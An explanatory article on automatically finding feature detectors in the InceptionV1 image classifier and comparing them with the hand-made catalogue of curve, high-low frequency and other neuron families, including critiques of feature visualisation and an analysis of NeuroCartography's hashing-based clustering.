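# Finding feature detectors in vision networks automatically, and checking them against those found by hand

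## What a feature detector is and what automation has to do

In a neural network that classifies images, a feature detector is a neuron, or a weighted combination of neurons, that responds to one describable visual property, such as an edge at a given angle, a curve, a patch of fur or a dog's head. Engineers choose the network's layout and give it labelled photographs, and an optimisation procedure adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network labels most photographs correctly. Detectors form during this training without anyone designing them, so anyone who wants to know how the network gets from pixels to a label has to find them.

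Around 2020, a small group of researchers, mostly at OpenAI, did this by eye for the early layers of one classifier, InceptionV1. Others have since written programs to do the same job, and the programs' output can be checked against the results found by hand.

### What one neuron computes

A convolutional network works in layers, each of which takes in a grid of numbers and puts out another. At the input the grid is the picture itself, with three numbers (red, green and blue) at each pixel. Every later grid has one number per neuron at each position, often several hundred. A neuron consists of a small block of weights and one extra number, the bias. To get its response at a position, the network multiplies the weights with the patch of the previous grid around that position, adds everything up, adds the bias, and replaces a negative result with zero:

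$$a_k(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{i,j,c} w_k(i,j,c)\,h_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

Here $h_c$ is the response of neuron $c$ in the previous layer, $i$ and $j$ run over the patch, and $b_k$ is the bias of neuron $k$. The quantity after the comma is the pre-activation. Replacing negative pre-activations with zero is called ReLU (rectified linear unit), and a neuron fires wherever its pre-activation is above zero.

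A neuron applies the same weights at every position in an image, so it produces a grid of responses, called its activation map. If a neuron detects the upper arc of a circle, its map for a photo of a teacup would be close to zero nearly everywhere and high along one stretch of the rim. The map shows where the neuron responds, but a person still has to work out what it is responding to.

The responses of all the neurons in a layer at one position form an activation vector $h$. A direction is a vector $v$ of the same length that specifies a weighted combination of those neurons, and its response at that position is the dot product $v\cdot h$. A single neuron is the special case in which $v$ has a one in one place and zeros elsewhere. The dot product gives no reason to treat a single neuron as more meaningful than any other combination, although the step that sets negative values to zero acts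 on each neuron separately.

### How InceptionV1 is laid out

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which won the classification task in that year's contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network begins with three plain convolutional layers, named conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2. Nine "Inception blocks" follow, named mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. Researchers shorten these names, so 3b:379 means neuron 379 of mixed3b.

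Inside a block, the data runs through four parallel branches. Three of them apply weights to patches of 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 positions. The fourth takes the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood and then applies a 1×1 convolution. The 3×3 and 5×5 branches begin with a 1×1 convolution that cuts the number of channels, which, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Multi-Branch Networks (GoogLeNet)* explains, reduces the model's complexity. The block then stacks the four outputs into one grid. According to Szegedy and colleagues, the grid in mixed3b has 28×28 positions and 480 neurons: 128 from the 1×1 branch, 192 from the 3×3, 96 from the 5×5 and 64 from the pooling branch.

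The branches matter in a search for detectors because training tends to sort related neurons into the same one. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) counted 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b, all in the 5×5 branch, which holds only a fifth of the layer. They put the odds of that happening by chance below 1 in 10²⁰. In mixed3a, one layer earlier, the 5×5 branch holds all nine neurons that tell black-and-white from colour. They concede that the larger patch size might explain some of the sorting, but argue that it can hardly explain all of it, since the 5×5 branches in these two layers have the same patch size but very different contents.

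### Three ways to look at one neuron

Neuron 3b:379 is probably the most closely studied neuron in the network. It is the main example in *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), and it is a good neuron for introducing the tools.

Feature visualisation, described by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) in *Feature Visualization*, synthesises an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron or another part of a network. A program starts from an arbitrary image and changes the pixels step by step to raise the neuron's response. For 3b:379 the result is a curve at one orientation, with contrasting colours on its two sides and faint short lines sticking out at right angles. The method gives causal evidence, since every mark in the picture is there because it raised the activation. Cammarata and colleagues also added a term to the optimisation that rewards pictures for differing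 from one another, and they still got curves. If the neuron had responded about equally to something else, that should have appeared too.

A synthetic image of this kind is an extreme stimulus, and a neuron could behave differently at the moderate activations that photographs produce. Dataset examples can show whether it does. They are real images, or crops of them, chosen by how strongly they activate the neuron. The crops that activate 3b:379 most strongly contain curves much like the synthesised one, while those that activate it more weakly contain curves that are too flat or slightly turned. Crops with pre-activations around zero mostly show straight lines or no arc at all, and those with the most negative values show curves more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases.

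Dataset examples can also mislead. Many of the images that most strongly activate 3b:379 are clocks, so someone who saw only those could reasonably label it a "clock detector". The usual precaution is to include images that activate the unit less strongly. For instance, Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, divided the range from zero to the highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and drew random examples from each.

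A tuning curve, a method from visual neuroscience, plots a detector's response while one property of the stimulus varies. Cammarata and colleagues took images that made a curve neuron fire, rotated them, and recorded the responses. Each neuron's plot has a single bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stops responding, another starts. This is good evidence that the ten curve neurons of mixed3b form a family, a set of neurons that detect variants of the same feature. However, an experimenter can draw a tuning curve only after guessing which property to vary. That guess is easy for curves, but it takes most of the effort when nobody has studied the neuron before.

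### Why a neuron may not be a detector

So far "neuron" and "detector" have been nearly interchangeable, which seems safe for 3b:379 but not for some other neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neuron 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Its feature visualisations show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no shared shape that might explain all three responses. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

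A neuron that responds to varied images is not necessarily polysemantic. The same essay describes a neuron that fires for dogs' heads whether they face left or right, because the network first detects the two cases separately and then merges them. The images differ considerably, but they all show a dog's head. Telling such a neuron from a polysemantic one requires judging what counts as one thing, which is hard to automate.

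The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Olah and colleagues saw what looks like superposition arising between two layers. The layer mixed4c contains a neuron that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car signal goes instead to several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs.

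A little algebra shows why this need not ruin the network's accuracy. Let $d$ and $c$ be directions of length one for "dog" and "car", and suppose an image contains dog in amount $\alpha$ and car in amount $\beta$. The activation vector is then

$$h=\alpha d+\beta c .$$

A neuron in the following layer that reads out the car direction receives

$$c\cdot h=\beta+\alpha\,(c\cdot d).$$

If there is no dog, $\alpha$ is zero and the reading is exact. If there is a dog and no car, the reading is $\alpha\,(c\cdot d)$, which is small when the two directions are nearly perpendicular, and a negative bias can push it below zero. Errors arise mainly when a dog and a car appear at the same spot, which is rare in photographs. A layer of $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. The claim that the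 network packs features together to save neurons is an inference from this geometry. The researchers observed the car neuron in one layer and its dispersal in the next.

Inspecting a layer neuron by neuron is unreliable because one neuron may contribute to several detectors, and a detector may have no neuron of its own. A car detector spread across several dog neurons, for example, would show up only as a few odd dog neurons. Connections are also harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

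Even the curve family has this problem, since its ten neurons leave gaps at some orientations. In 2024, Gorton found directions that respond to curves in several of the gaps by using sparse autoencoders, which are models that rebuild a layer's activity from a few active directions out of a large learned set. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also treats polysemantic neurons as the main obstacle to the original neuron-by-neuron project, and examines the network's later layers. Some of InceptionV1 does have one detector per neuron, but that is a poor assumption to build into a search.

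### The task, and why people cannot do it all by hand

An automated method must take a trained network and a supply of images and return a list of detectors, each a neuron or a direction in a named layer. It must also sort the detectors into families and give evidence that each one detects what the list claims. The number of detectors is not known in advance, and under superposition it can exceed the number of neurons.

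InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons. The introduction to the *Circuits* thread, the series in which the online journal Distill published the early studies done by hand, called that a large number, but one that a group could tackle. Cammarata and colleagues expected the curve family to take a week, but it took them months. At one month per ten neurons, the whole network would take one person more than 80 years.

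That calculation overstates the time needed to find a neuron's main function by hand. The same researchers say that they understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance, and that a feature visualisation with some dataset examples is usually enough to identify a neuron's main function. Spending a few minutes on each of 10,000 neurons is feasible, and this has more or less been done for the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers. But a quick look can miss a weak second meaning, which is what distinguishes a polysemantic neuron from a clean detector.

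Grouping neurons by hand scales worse than listing them. The 480 neurons of mixed3b make 114,960 pairs, and anyone who sorts them by eye will compare only the pairs that already look promising. Finding directions by hand is harder still, because the possible combinations of 480 neurons form a continuum that nobody can go through one by one, so some method has to propose which combinations to examine. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) compares neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which make up every English word, though studying them teaches us much less about what English can express than studying the common words does. It also notes that people are bad at comparing large numbers of examples without some structure to help them.

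Deciding what a neuron detects still takes human judgement. Dataset examples show that neuron 406 of mixed4a fires for the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues prefer to call it a tilted-circle detector, but they say this is a judgement call. Without the dataset examples, it looks like an upward-facing curve detector with some confusing extra responses, and a program that classified it as a curve detector would not be plainly wrong.

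### Two meanings of agreement

When a paper reports that an automatic method agrees with human findings, it may mean recovery or coherence. Recovery means that the method returned a neuron, direction or group that matches a detector already found by hand. Measuring it requires a reference list and a rule for what counts as a match, such as a tuning curve that peaks at the same angle. Coherence means that people look at a group the method produced and agree that its members detect one thing. Measuring it requires viewers but no reference list, so it is much easier to do in networks that nobody has catalogued.

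Finding coherent groups of neurons doesn't guarantee recovering the families found by hand, or the reverse. Suppose a program groups the curve detector 3b:379 with a few neurons from later layers because clocks appear among the images that activate each neuron most strongly. Viewers who see those images will agree at once that the group is about clocks, so the group is coherent, but the results don't include the curve family.

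A neuron can also match an entry in the hand-made catalogue and still look like a detector for more than one feature. The catalogue lists 3b:359 as a "double curve" detector, a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. A program that returns this neuron has recovered a catalogue entry, but viewers may well see two features in it. Gorton's work gives some support to that view. It found that the neuron breaks down mainly into two single-curve directions and a leftover double-curve one, which weakens as the autoencoder's penalty on activity rises.

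Low recovery is also ambiguous because the reference list can be incomplete. For example, the directions that fill the gaps between the curve neurons match no neuron in the catalogue, so strict scoring would count them all as false positives.

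## The detectors found by hand in InceptionV1

A recovery score means little if the reference list is poor. For InceptionV1, the list is the catalogue that Olah and colleagues published in 2020, which sorts the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families. It grew out of Chris Olah's wish to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in the network. He drafted the text, drawing on what his whole team had learned about InceptionV1.

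### How the team sorted the neurons

To classify a neuron, the team looked at its feature visualisation, its dataset examples, and the weights on either side of it, which show which neurons in the previous layer excite or inhibit it and which neurons in the next layer use it. A few neurons got entire articles, while many others got a few minutes of what the team calls cursory investigation. Readers of the online version can click on any neuron to see the 50 neurons it connects to most strongly in each neighbouring layer, so anyone who suspects cherry-picking can check.

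As expected, most neurons in the first layer, conv2d0, are either Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors. A Gabor filter's weights form a small patch of light and dark stripes at one angle, so it responds to edges. A colour-contrast detector responds where one colour meets a very different one. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter piece on the catalogue, puts these two families at 85% of the layer. Both are messier here than in other networks. The team guesses that this is because the training signal hardly reached the first layers, since InceptionV1 predates the techniques that now make deep networks easier to train.

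Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite signs, and the next layer makes use of this. Suppose one filter gives $g$ at some position before negative values become zero. Its partner gives $-g$, and a neuron in conv2d1 that adds the two outputs receives

$$\max(0,g)+\max(0,-g)=|g| ,$$

which is the same whether the dark side of the edge lies on the left or the right. The catalogue's name for such neurons is "complex Gabor" detectors, after the complex cells of the visual cortex, which also respond to an edge without regard to its exact position.

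Detectors for simple shapes appear in conv2d2. About a quarter of its neurons prefer a single long line, and others respond to tiny curves, corners or textures. The families become more varied in mixed3a. The black-and-white detector there has a circuit that is easy to read. Almost all its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so it fires when none of them does. Triangle detectors combine lines from the layer before, but later layers mostly seem to use them to detect several edges at once, so their name describes what excites them better than how the network uses them.

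Mixed3b, the last layer in the catalogue, has more than a dozen families. They include detectors for spirals, S-shapes and fur that parts in a given direction, as well as crude detectors for very small heads. Another family, the boundary detectors, combines edges with changes of colour and texture to find where one object stops and another begins. The layer also has many neurons that the team could not describe neatly. Some seem to be early steps towards detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things.

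Olah and colleagues call the families "ad-hoc" and say that people defined them by grouping features that looked alike. They suspect that some families are real, but describe many others as categories of convenience or as groupings in which they have low confidence. They leave open whether the taxonomy reflects natural clusters or is merely useful to people. They say it is meant to help researchers navigate and discuss the network. They also released the groupings as JSON files, one per layer, and a program can compare its own groups with these files without accounting for the uncertainty about the families.

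### Ten curve detectors and four claims about them

The curve detectors of mixed3b are the most studied part of the catalogue. Cammarata and colleagues chose them in 2020 because researchers disagreed about whether neurons in vision networks track describable properties. Almost everyone accepted that the first layer contains edge detectors, and a curve is only modestly more complex than an edge. Artificial curves are also easy to draw, so experimenters can test the neurons on curves of known angle and radius.

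The study separates four things that "this neuron detects curves" could mean. Causality means that the neuron responds to curves themselves and not to something that tends to accompany them. Generality means that it responds to curves with a wide range of radii, colours, brightness levels and textures. Purity means that it has no meaningful second function. The family claim is that the ten neurons together cover every orientation.

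The evidence for causality comes from feature visualisation and an analysis called attribution. The clocks among the top images for neuron 3b:379 are misleading because an activation is a single number, so it doesn't show which part of an image is responsible. The pre-activation is a bias plus a weighted sum of responses in mixed3a, so multiplying a weight by its response gives the exact contribution of one neuron at one position. Cammarata and colleagues took the absolute values of these products, to keep inhibitory contributions as well, and synthesised an image for the resulting combination of mixed3a neurons. For images that excite 3b:379, the synthesised images show curves.

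To test the purity of 3b:379, Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The team drew a fixed number of images from each band of 100 units of activation, because a random sample would have contained almost no strong activations. An image counted as a "curve" if it had an arc at roughly the neuron's preferred orientation across most of its width, and as an "imperfect curve" if the arc had a significant defect, such as being too flat. Images with no curve were labelled "unrelated", and those with an arc more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation were labelled "opposing curve". The four groups separated cleanly by activation.

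Quite a few images activated the neuron but had neither of the curve labels. Attribution revealed faint arcs in many of them. Cammarata had also begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, and he could not always tell a subtle curve from an illusion. The team concluded that the neuron outperforms a person on such images. That may well be true, but it makes the claim of purity hard to refute, because an apparent error by the neuron can be reclassified as the labeller's error whenever an analysis of the same network shows an arc.

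Another difficulty is that strong activations are very rare. The neuron fires in about 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and its positive activations roughly follow an exponential distribution. Strong responses are too rare to see on a plot of how often each activation occurs, and the neuron responds weakly or not at all to most images labelled as curves. The team attributes this partly to labelling errors. It gave no precision-recall curve, which would summarise the detector's false alarms and misses, because those errors would dominate it.

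Their alternative was to weight each activation by its size. If $p(a)$ is the frequency of activation $a$, and $q(a)$ is the fraction of labelled images at that activation that show curves or imperfect curves, then the share of the neuron's expected output that comes from curves is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty a\,p(a)\,q(a)\,da}{\int_0^\infty a\,p(a)\,da} .$$

This came to 55%. The weighting matters a lot because, if the distribution were exactly exponential, the strongest 5% of firings would supply about 20% of the total output. Weighting seems reasonable, since later layers receive the size of a response and not just whether it occurred. Almost half of the output still has no curve label, which the team interprets as labelling error and noise. The experiment makes a common second meaning unlikely, but it cannot exclude a weak or rare one.

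### Drawing curves for the neurons

Photographs contain curves of every kind but don't come with measurements of them, so Cammarata and colleagues drew their own, varying orientation and curvature independently, and plotted each neuron's response as a heatmap. Visual neuroscientists had long used artificial stimuli in this way. Some of these simple drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. The drawings that excited a neuron most had about the same orientation and curvature as its feature visualisation, so two quite different methods gave similar results.

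The heatmaps show a triangle because tightly curved drawings excite a neuron over a wide range of orientations and nearly straight ones over a narrow range. This makes sense, since a tight arc contains many orientations and a straight line contains one. Even a straight edge excites a curve neuron somewhat if it is at the right angle. The team suspected that the neurons might respond to any shape with a suitably oriented part, so they also tested drawings of angles. An angle excites a neuron when one side lines up with the neuron's preferred curve, and does so most when the whole angle resembles that curve. The response grew as the team gradually rounded off the corner. Changing a curve's colour or filling it in made little difference.

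The heatmaps also contain fine wisps, where a barely visible change in a drawing changes the response by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues therefore call the detectors fragile. "Detects curves" is a good description of how the neurons behave on most curves, but it does not guarantee their response to any particular one.

The team compared whole families of neurons using radial tuning curves, which plot responses around a circle by stimulus orientation. They found curve neurons in four successive layers. Those in conv2d2 and mixed3a have "echoes", weak responses to curves facing the opposite way, but the ten in mixed3b do not. The curve neurons in mixed4a seem to respond more to particular objects than to abstract shapes.

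The mixed3b plot also has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, which casts doubt on the claim that the family covers all orientations. Cammarata and colleagues partly explained the gaps by pointing to "double curve" neurons, which help to fill them, but the coverage then depends on neurons that are arguably two detectors each. Gorton found directions that fill several gaps with single curves instead, and researchers have since asked whether the whole family is better described as one continuous object. There is therefore very good evidence that these ten neurons detect curves, but not that they are the network's complete set of curve detectors.

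### Fifteen detectors for a change of texture

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) described a family of detectors that they had not expected. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a respond when one side of their receptive field has a high-frequency pattern (fine, busy detail) and the other side has a low-frequency one (something smooth or blurred). This finding helps answer a possible objection that people find curve detectors because they expect curves.

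The functional tests resemble those for curves. Every feature visualisation shows the contrast in frequency, even when the optimisation rewards variety. The photographs that excite one of these neurons most include a microphone's latticework and a hummingbird's head feathers, both sharp against a blurred background. They also include an MP3 player's brushed metal beside its shiny screen, so the neurons can also respond to a contrast within a single object. In synthetic images that varied the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies, each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered the full circle.

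The article then goes into how the network builds these detectors. Schubert and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table of numbers by a few simple parts, to the weights that lead into the detectors from earlier layers. For detector $k$, the weight at position $(x,y)$ from neuron $c$ comes out as roughly

$$W_k(x,y,c)\approx S^{H}_k(x,y)\,u^{H}(c)+S^{L}_k(x,y)\,u^{L}(c) .$$

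The lists $u^H$ and $u^L$, which contain no negative numbers, pick out earlier neurons that respond to high and low frequencies respectively. Both lists are the same for every detector, and only the spatial patterns $S_k$ differ. The low-frequency part inhibits where the high-frequency part excites, and rotating this arrangement gives a detector for another angle. In a separate test with plain textures, the neurons picked out by each list responded to the expected frequencies, mostly regardless of orientation.

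The article points out that this result may partly reflect InceptionV1's architecture, because the network computes these weights through a narrow intermediate step whose structure closely resembles the factorisation. But the same two parts appeared in networks that lack this step. Schubert and colleagues found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network.

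The connections to the next layer fit the description as well. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight help detect boundaries. Many of them accept a change of frequency in either direction, which makes sense if they only detect whether something has ended. The main evidence missing for this family is an equivalent of the blind labelling. The photographs in the article are those that produce the strongest responses, so they reveal little about what makes the neurons fire weakly.

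### The resemblance to neurons in mice

In March 2026 the press reported a new type of neuron in the visual cortex of mice. AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* describes receptive fields with two parts that specialise in different spatial frequencies. The research paper behind the news compares these neurons with artificial detectors, which the article does not mention.

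Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, showed mice 5,100 photographs, recorded thousands of neurons, and trained a network to predict each neuron's response. They used the network to synthesise 20 images per neuron that differed from one another as much as possible while still producing at least 85% of the maximum predicted response. When they showed these images to the same mice, the real neurons responded at about 75% of the level produced by their single best image, so the synthetic images worked nearly as well in the animal as in the network.

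For many neurons, one part of the receptive field was selective for a fixed pattern, while the other responded to any crop from a particular texture. In about three quarters of the neurons, the part that responded to different crops was tuned to higher frequencies. In simulations, almost all the neurons responded more strongly to images with a boundary than to images of a single uniform grating.

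The paper claims fairly little about the resemblance. In the discussion, Ding and colleagues write that the property "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors, citing the 2021 article, and suggest that it "may be" a feature that biological and artificial systems share for detecting boundaries. The abstract of their preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), had gone further, referring to "universal visual representations" that govern both kinds of system. The published abstract does not include this claim. The parallel makes high-low frequency detectors seem less likely to be a quirk of one classifier, but it is not evidence that the catalogue assigned the right fifteen neurons to the family.

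### Can researchers trust feature visualisations?

Almost every entry in the catalogue depends to some extent on feature visualisation. Schubert and colleagues argue for the method on the grounds that it "establishes a causal link", which is correct for the synthetic image. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined the separate question of whether photographs excite the neuron in the same way.

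Geirhos and colleagues first made InceptionV1 produce misleading feature visualisations by adding a small circuit, which includes a classifier that tells photographs from synthetic images. For a photograph, the circuit passes on the response of, say, the feather unit, and for a synthetic image it passes on the response of an unrelated unit. The visualisations of the whole last layer could then be made to show anything, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This matters for an auditor who receives a network from somebody with something to hide, but much less for the catalogue, since nobody suspects InceptionV1 of containing such a circuit. Geirhos and colleagues present the trick mainly as a proof of concept.

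Their test on the unaltered InceptionV1 is more troubling. Each unit in the last layer represents one known class, so a good visualisation of the "cat" unit should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations from visualisations with those from photographs of the same class in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored near 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

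The experiment tested units in the last layer, so its result may not apply directly to curve detectors. An image synthesised for a cat unit has to pass through the entire network, and the optimisation can exploit every layer. An image for the curve detector 3b:379 passes through five layers and covers a small patch. The same check could be run on neurons like 3b:379, using drawn or photographed curves in place of photographs of cats. Until someone reports such a test, the experiment is only a reason for caution about the catalogue.

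Geirhos and colleagues also prove a theorem that does apply to every neuron. Let $f(x)$ be a neuron's response to image $x$, with minimum $f_{\min}$ and maximum $f_{\max}$. Someone who knows only these two values and the images that produce them can guess the midpoint for any other image and never be wrong by more than $(f_{\max}-f_{\min})/2$. They show that no rule based on the same information can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any $f$, another function $f'$ has the same extremes, but the rule is wrong about it by at least that much on some image. This remains true when the functions are restricted to neural networks.

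The theorem is hard to dispute as a statement about guarantees, since you can infer very little about a function from its peak. But it is a worst-case result about someone who looks only at the extremes. Cammarata and colleagues measured responses between the extremes, using labelled photographs from the whole range of activation and drawings that varied step by step. Those measurements rule out many of the alternative functions that the theorem allows. When researchers have only looked quickly at a neuron's visualisation and its top few photographs, they can rule out far fewer.

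Olah had conceded part of the criticism beforehand. The 2017 article on feature visualisation stated that the method alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. The 2020 catalogue compares a visualisation to a variable name in a program, which replaces an arbitrary number with something memorable but is not meant to capture everything the neuron does. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the method to explore a network, always together with other evidence such as dataset examples, but not to confirm a hypothesis.

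The synthetic images may also not help people at all. In two 2021 studies cited by Geirhos and colleagues, Borowski and colleagues found synthetic images significantly less informative than natural ones for judging a network's activations, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence that synthetic images gave people a better causal understanding than simpler alternatives. This suggests giving more weight to the catalogue's photographs, tuning curves and connections than to the synthetic images that represent its neurons.

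### How far the catalogue can serve as ground truth

The evidence is much stronger for some families than for others, so the table lists them roughly from best supported to worst.

| Neurons | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ten curve detectors, mixed3b | Feature visualisation, blind labels, attribution, synthetic stimuli, tuning curves | Labels cover one neuron; the family has gaps |
| Fifteen high-low frequency detectors, mixed3a | Feature visualisation, top photographs, synthetic stimuli, connections, counterparts in other networks | Little is known about weak activations |
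| Gabor filters and colour contrast, conv2d0 | Weights that act directly on pixels; the same families in other networks | Untidy versions in InceptionV1 |
| Complex Gabors, black-and-white, small circles, triangles, boundaries, fur | A readable circuit for selected examples | Other members may not follow the example |
| Most other named families | Visualisations, photographs and weights, often after a brief look | Some are categories of convenience |
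| Leftover neurons, mixed3b | No agreed description | Nothing definite to recover |

The detectors at the top of the table work well as a positive control. If an automatic method finds nothing resembling the curve or high-low frequency detectors, the method is probably at fault, because several independent tests support those detectors. A mismatch further down the table is weaker evidence against the method. For example, a program that groups triangle detectors with other neurons that respond to several edges would score lower against the JSON files, but the catalogue's description of how later layers use triangles suggests that this grouping is at least as good as the one in the files.

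One team also made all the judgements, drawing on shared knowledge, so the catalogue can't show how often independent people would sort the neurons the same way. Without that figure, it is hard to know what score a good method should reach. If, hypothetically, two careful researchers agreed on only 70% of placements, a program that matched the catalogue on 75% would be doing about as well as could be expected.

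Agreement is also weaker evidence when a program uses the same information as the team did. Olah and colleagues consulted feature visualisations and connection weights, so a method that groups neurons by the similarity of their visualisations may repeat the team's mistakes as well as its discoveries. A method that uses only responses to photographs is a somewhat more independent check, though the team looked at photographs too. The best independent evidence comes from stimuli that neither the team nor the program used to sort the neurons, such as drawn curves of known orientation. Automatic labels cannot settle the matter by themselves, because some are disputed in the catalogue, including one that links an apparent detector of left-pointing whiskers to cats.

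## Clustering neurons that respond to the same thing

The people who made the catalogue put neurons into one family when the neurons looked alike to them. A program instead has to score how similar any two neurons are and then use the scores to form groups. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that does this for InceptionV1 in two passes. The first groups neurons loosely by the photographs that excite them most, and the second divides those groups by where in a photograph each neuron fires.

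Both passes compare neurons only within one layer. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), which presents a similar, later tool, notes that this makes the resulting concepts layer-dependent. For example, the curve neurons that Cammarata and colleagues found in four successive layers could never form a single group. The system also leaves out the three plain convolutional layers at the start of the network, so it shares only mixed3a and mixed3b with the hand-made catalogue.

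### First pass: shared top images

For every neuron, the program goes through ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, takes the highest value in the neuron's activation map as its response to each one, and keeps the 200 photographs with the highest responses. Call this set $X_i$ for neuron $i$. The similarity of two neurons is the Jaccard similarity of their sets, which is the number of photographs in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

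$$s=\frac{|X_i\cap X_j|}{|X_i\cup X_j|}$$

Two neurons that share $m$ of their 200 photographs have similarity $s=m/(400-m)$, so 36 shared photographs give about 0.1 and 19 give about 0.05. Even 19 is far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of 200 out of 1.2 million would share only 0.03 photographs on average.

To avoid comparing every neuron with every other, Park and colleagues estimate the similarity with min-hashing. The program numbers all the photographs in random order and records the lowest number in each neuron's set. For any two neurons, each photograph in either set is equally likely to have the lowest number, and the two results match only if the photograph with that number is in both sets. The probability of a match is therefore exactly $s$. Repeating this with new random orders gives each neuron a list of numbers, and similar neurons have lists that agree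 in many places.

The next step, locality-sensitive hashing, cuts each list into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers. Two neurons land in the same bucket if all $r$ numbers agree in at least one band. One band agrees with probability $s^r$ and fails to agree with probability $1-s^r$, so the chance that at least one of the $b$ bands agrees is

$$P(s)=1-(1-s^r)^b .$$

The first pass uses $r=3$ and $b=2000$. If two neurons share 36 photographs, $s^3$ is about 0.001, and they meet with probability $1-0.999^{2000}$, or 86%. The probability falls to 50% at about 26 shared photographs and to 22% at 19.

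This makes the first pass very permissive. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with about 1,200 photographs each. Suppose that two neurons draw all their top images from the same class, say analogue clocks, but are otherwise unrelated. Two random sets of 200 out of 1,200 share 33 photographs on average, which gives the first pass a probability of about 78% of grouping the neurons. It could easily group a neuron for clock hands with a neuron for round rims. Park and colleagues expect this, and give the example of neurons for cars and neurons for roads, which the first pass might group because cars and roads appear in the same pictures.

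The choice of $r$ matters far more than the choice of $b$. Park and colleagues tried values of $b$ from 5 to 2,500 and found that the groups stopped changing much after 1,500, because going from 1,500 bands to 2,500 moves the even-odds point only from 29 shared photographs to about 25. They also tried $r$ from 2 to 5, which with 2,000 bands moves that point from 7 shared photographs to 68. They settled on 3 because the middle values gave groups whose example patches looked coherent, and nothing in the procedure rewards agreement with families that people had already found.

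### Second pass: overlapping activation maps

The second pass takes each loose group and samples up to 100 photographs from the members' combined top images. For a photograph $x$, the program marks every position where neuron $i$ has a positive response, which gives a grid $Q_i(x)$ of true and false values. It then computes the Jaccard similarity of two such grids:

$$s_x=\frac{\text{number of positions where both neurons fire}}{\text{number of positions where at least one fires}}$$

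If neither neuron fires anywhere, the similarity counts as zero. The program again estimates similarity by hashing, now with $r=15$ and $b=20$, so two neurons match only if all 15 hash values are the same in at least one of 20 groups. Neurons with a similarity of 0.5 match 0.06% of the time, and those with a similarity of 0.9 match 99% of the time.

Park and colleagues then group two neurons together if they match on at least one of the sampled photographs, which raises these odds considerably. A pair with the same overlap on all 100 photographs would get $100\times 20=2000$ chances to match instead of 20. The last column of the table assumes that the overlap is the same on every photograph and that the program draws new random orders for each one.

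| Overlap of the two maps | Chance of a match on one photograph | Chance of a match on at least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 0.9% | 61% |
| 0.7 | 9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 51% | practically certain |
| 0.9 | 99% | practically certain |

The even-odds point falls from an overlap of 0.8 to just under 0.6. That seems a sensible threshold for pairs that behave consistently across photographs, but the rule is riskier for other pairs. Two neurons that overlap by 0.9 on one photograph and not at all on the other 99 will still end up in the same cluster, because a lack of overlap on other photographs can't cancel a match. Very sparse maps make such accidental matches more likely. If both neurons fire at only one position in a photograph, and it happens to be the same position, their overlap there is 1.

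The threshold at zero adds to this, because Park and colleagues describe the marked positions as highly activated, but even a tiny positive response passes the threshold. In the labelling experiment on 3b:379, most of the neuron's positive responses were weak, so its grid would mainly record where it responds weakly. A threshold relative to each neuron's maximum would come closer to marking only highly activated positions, though it would add another setting to choose.

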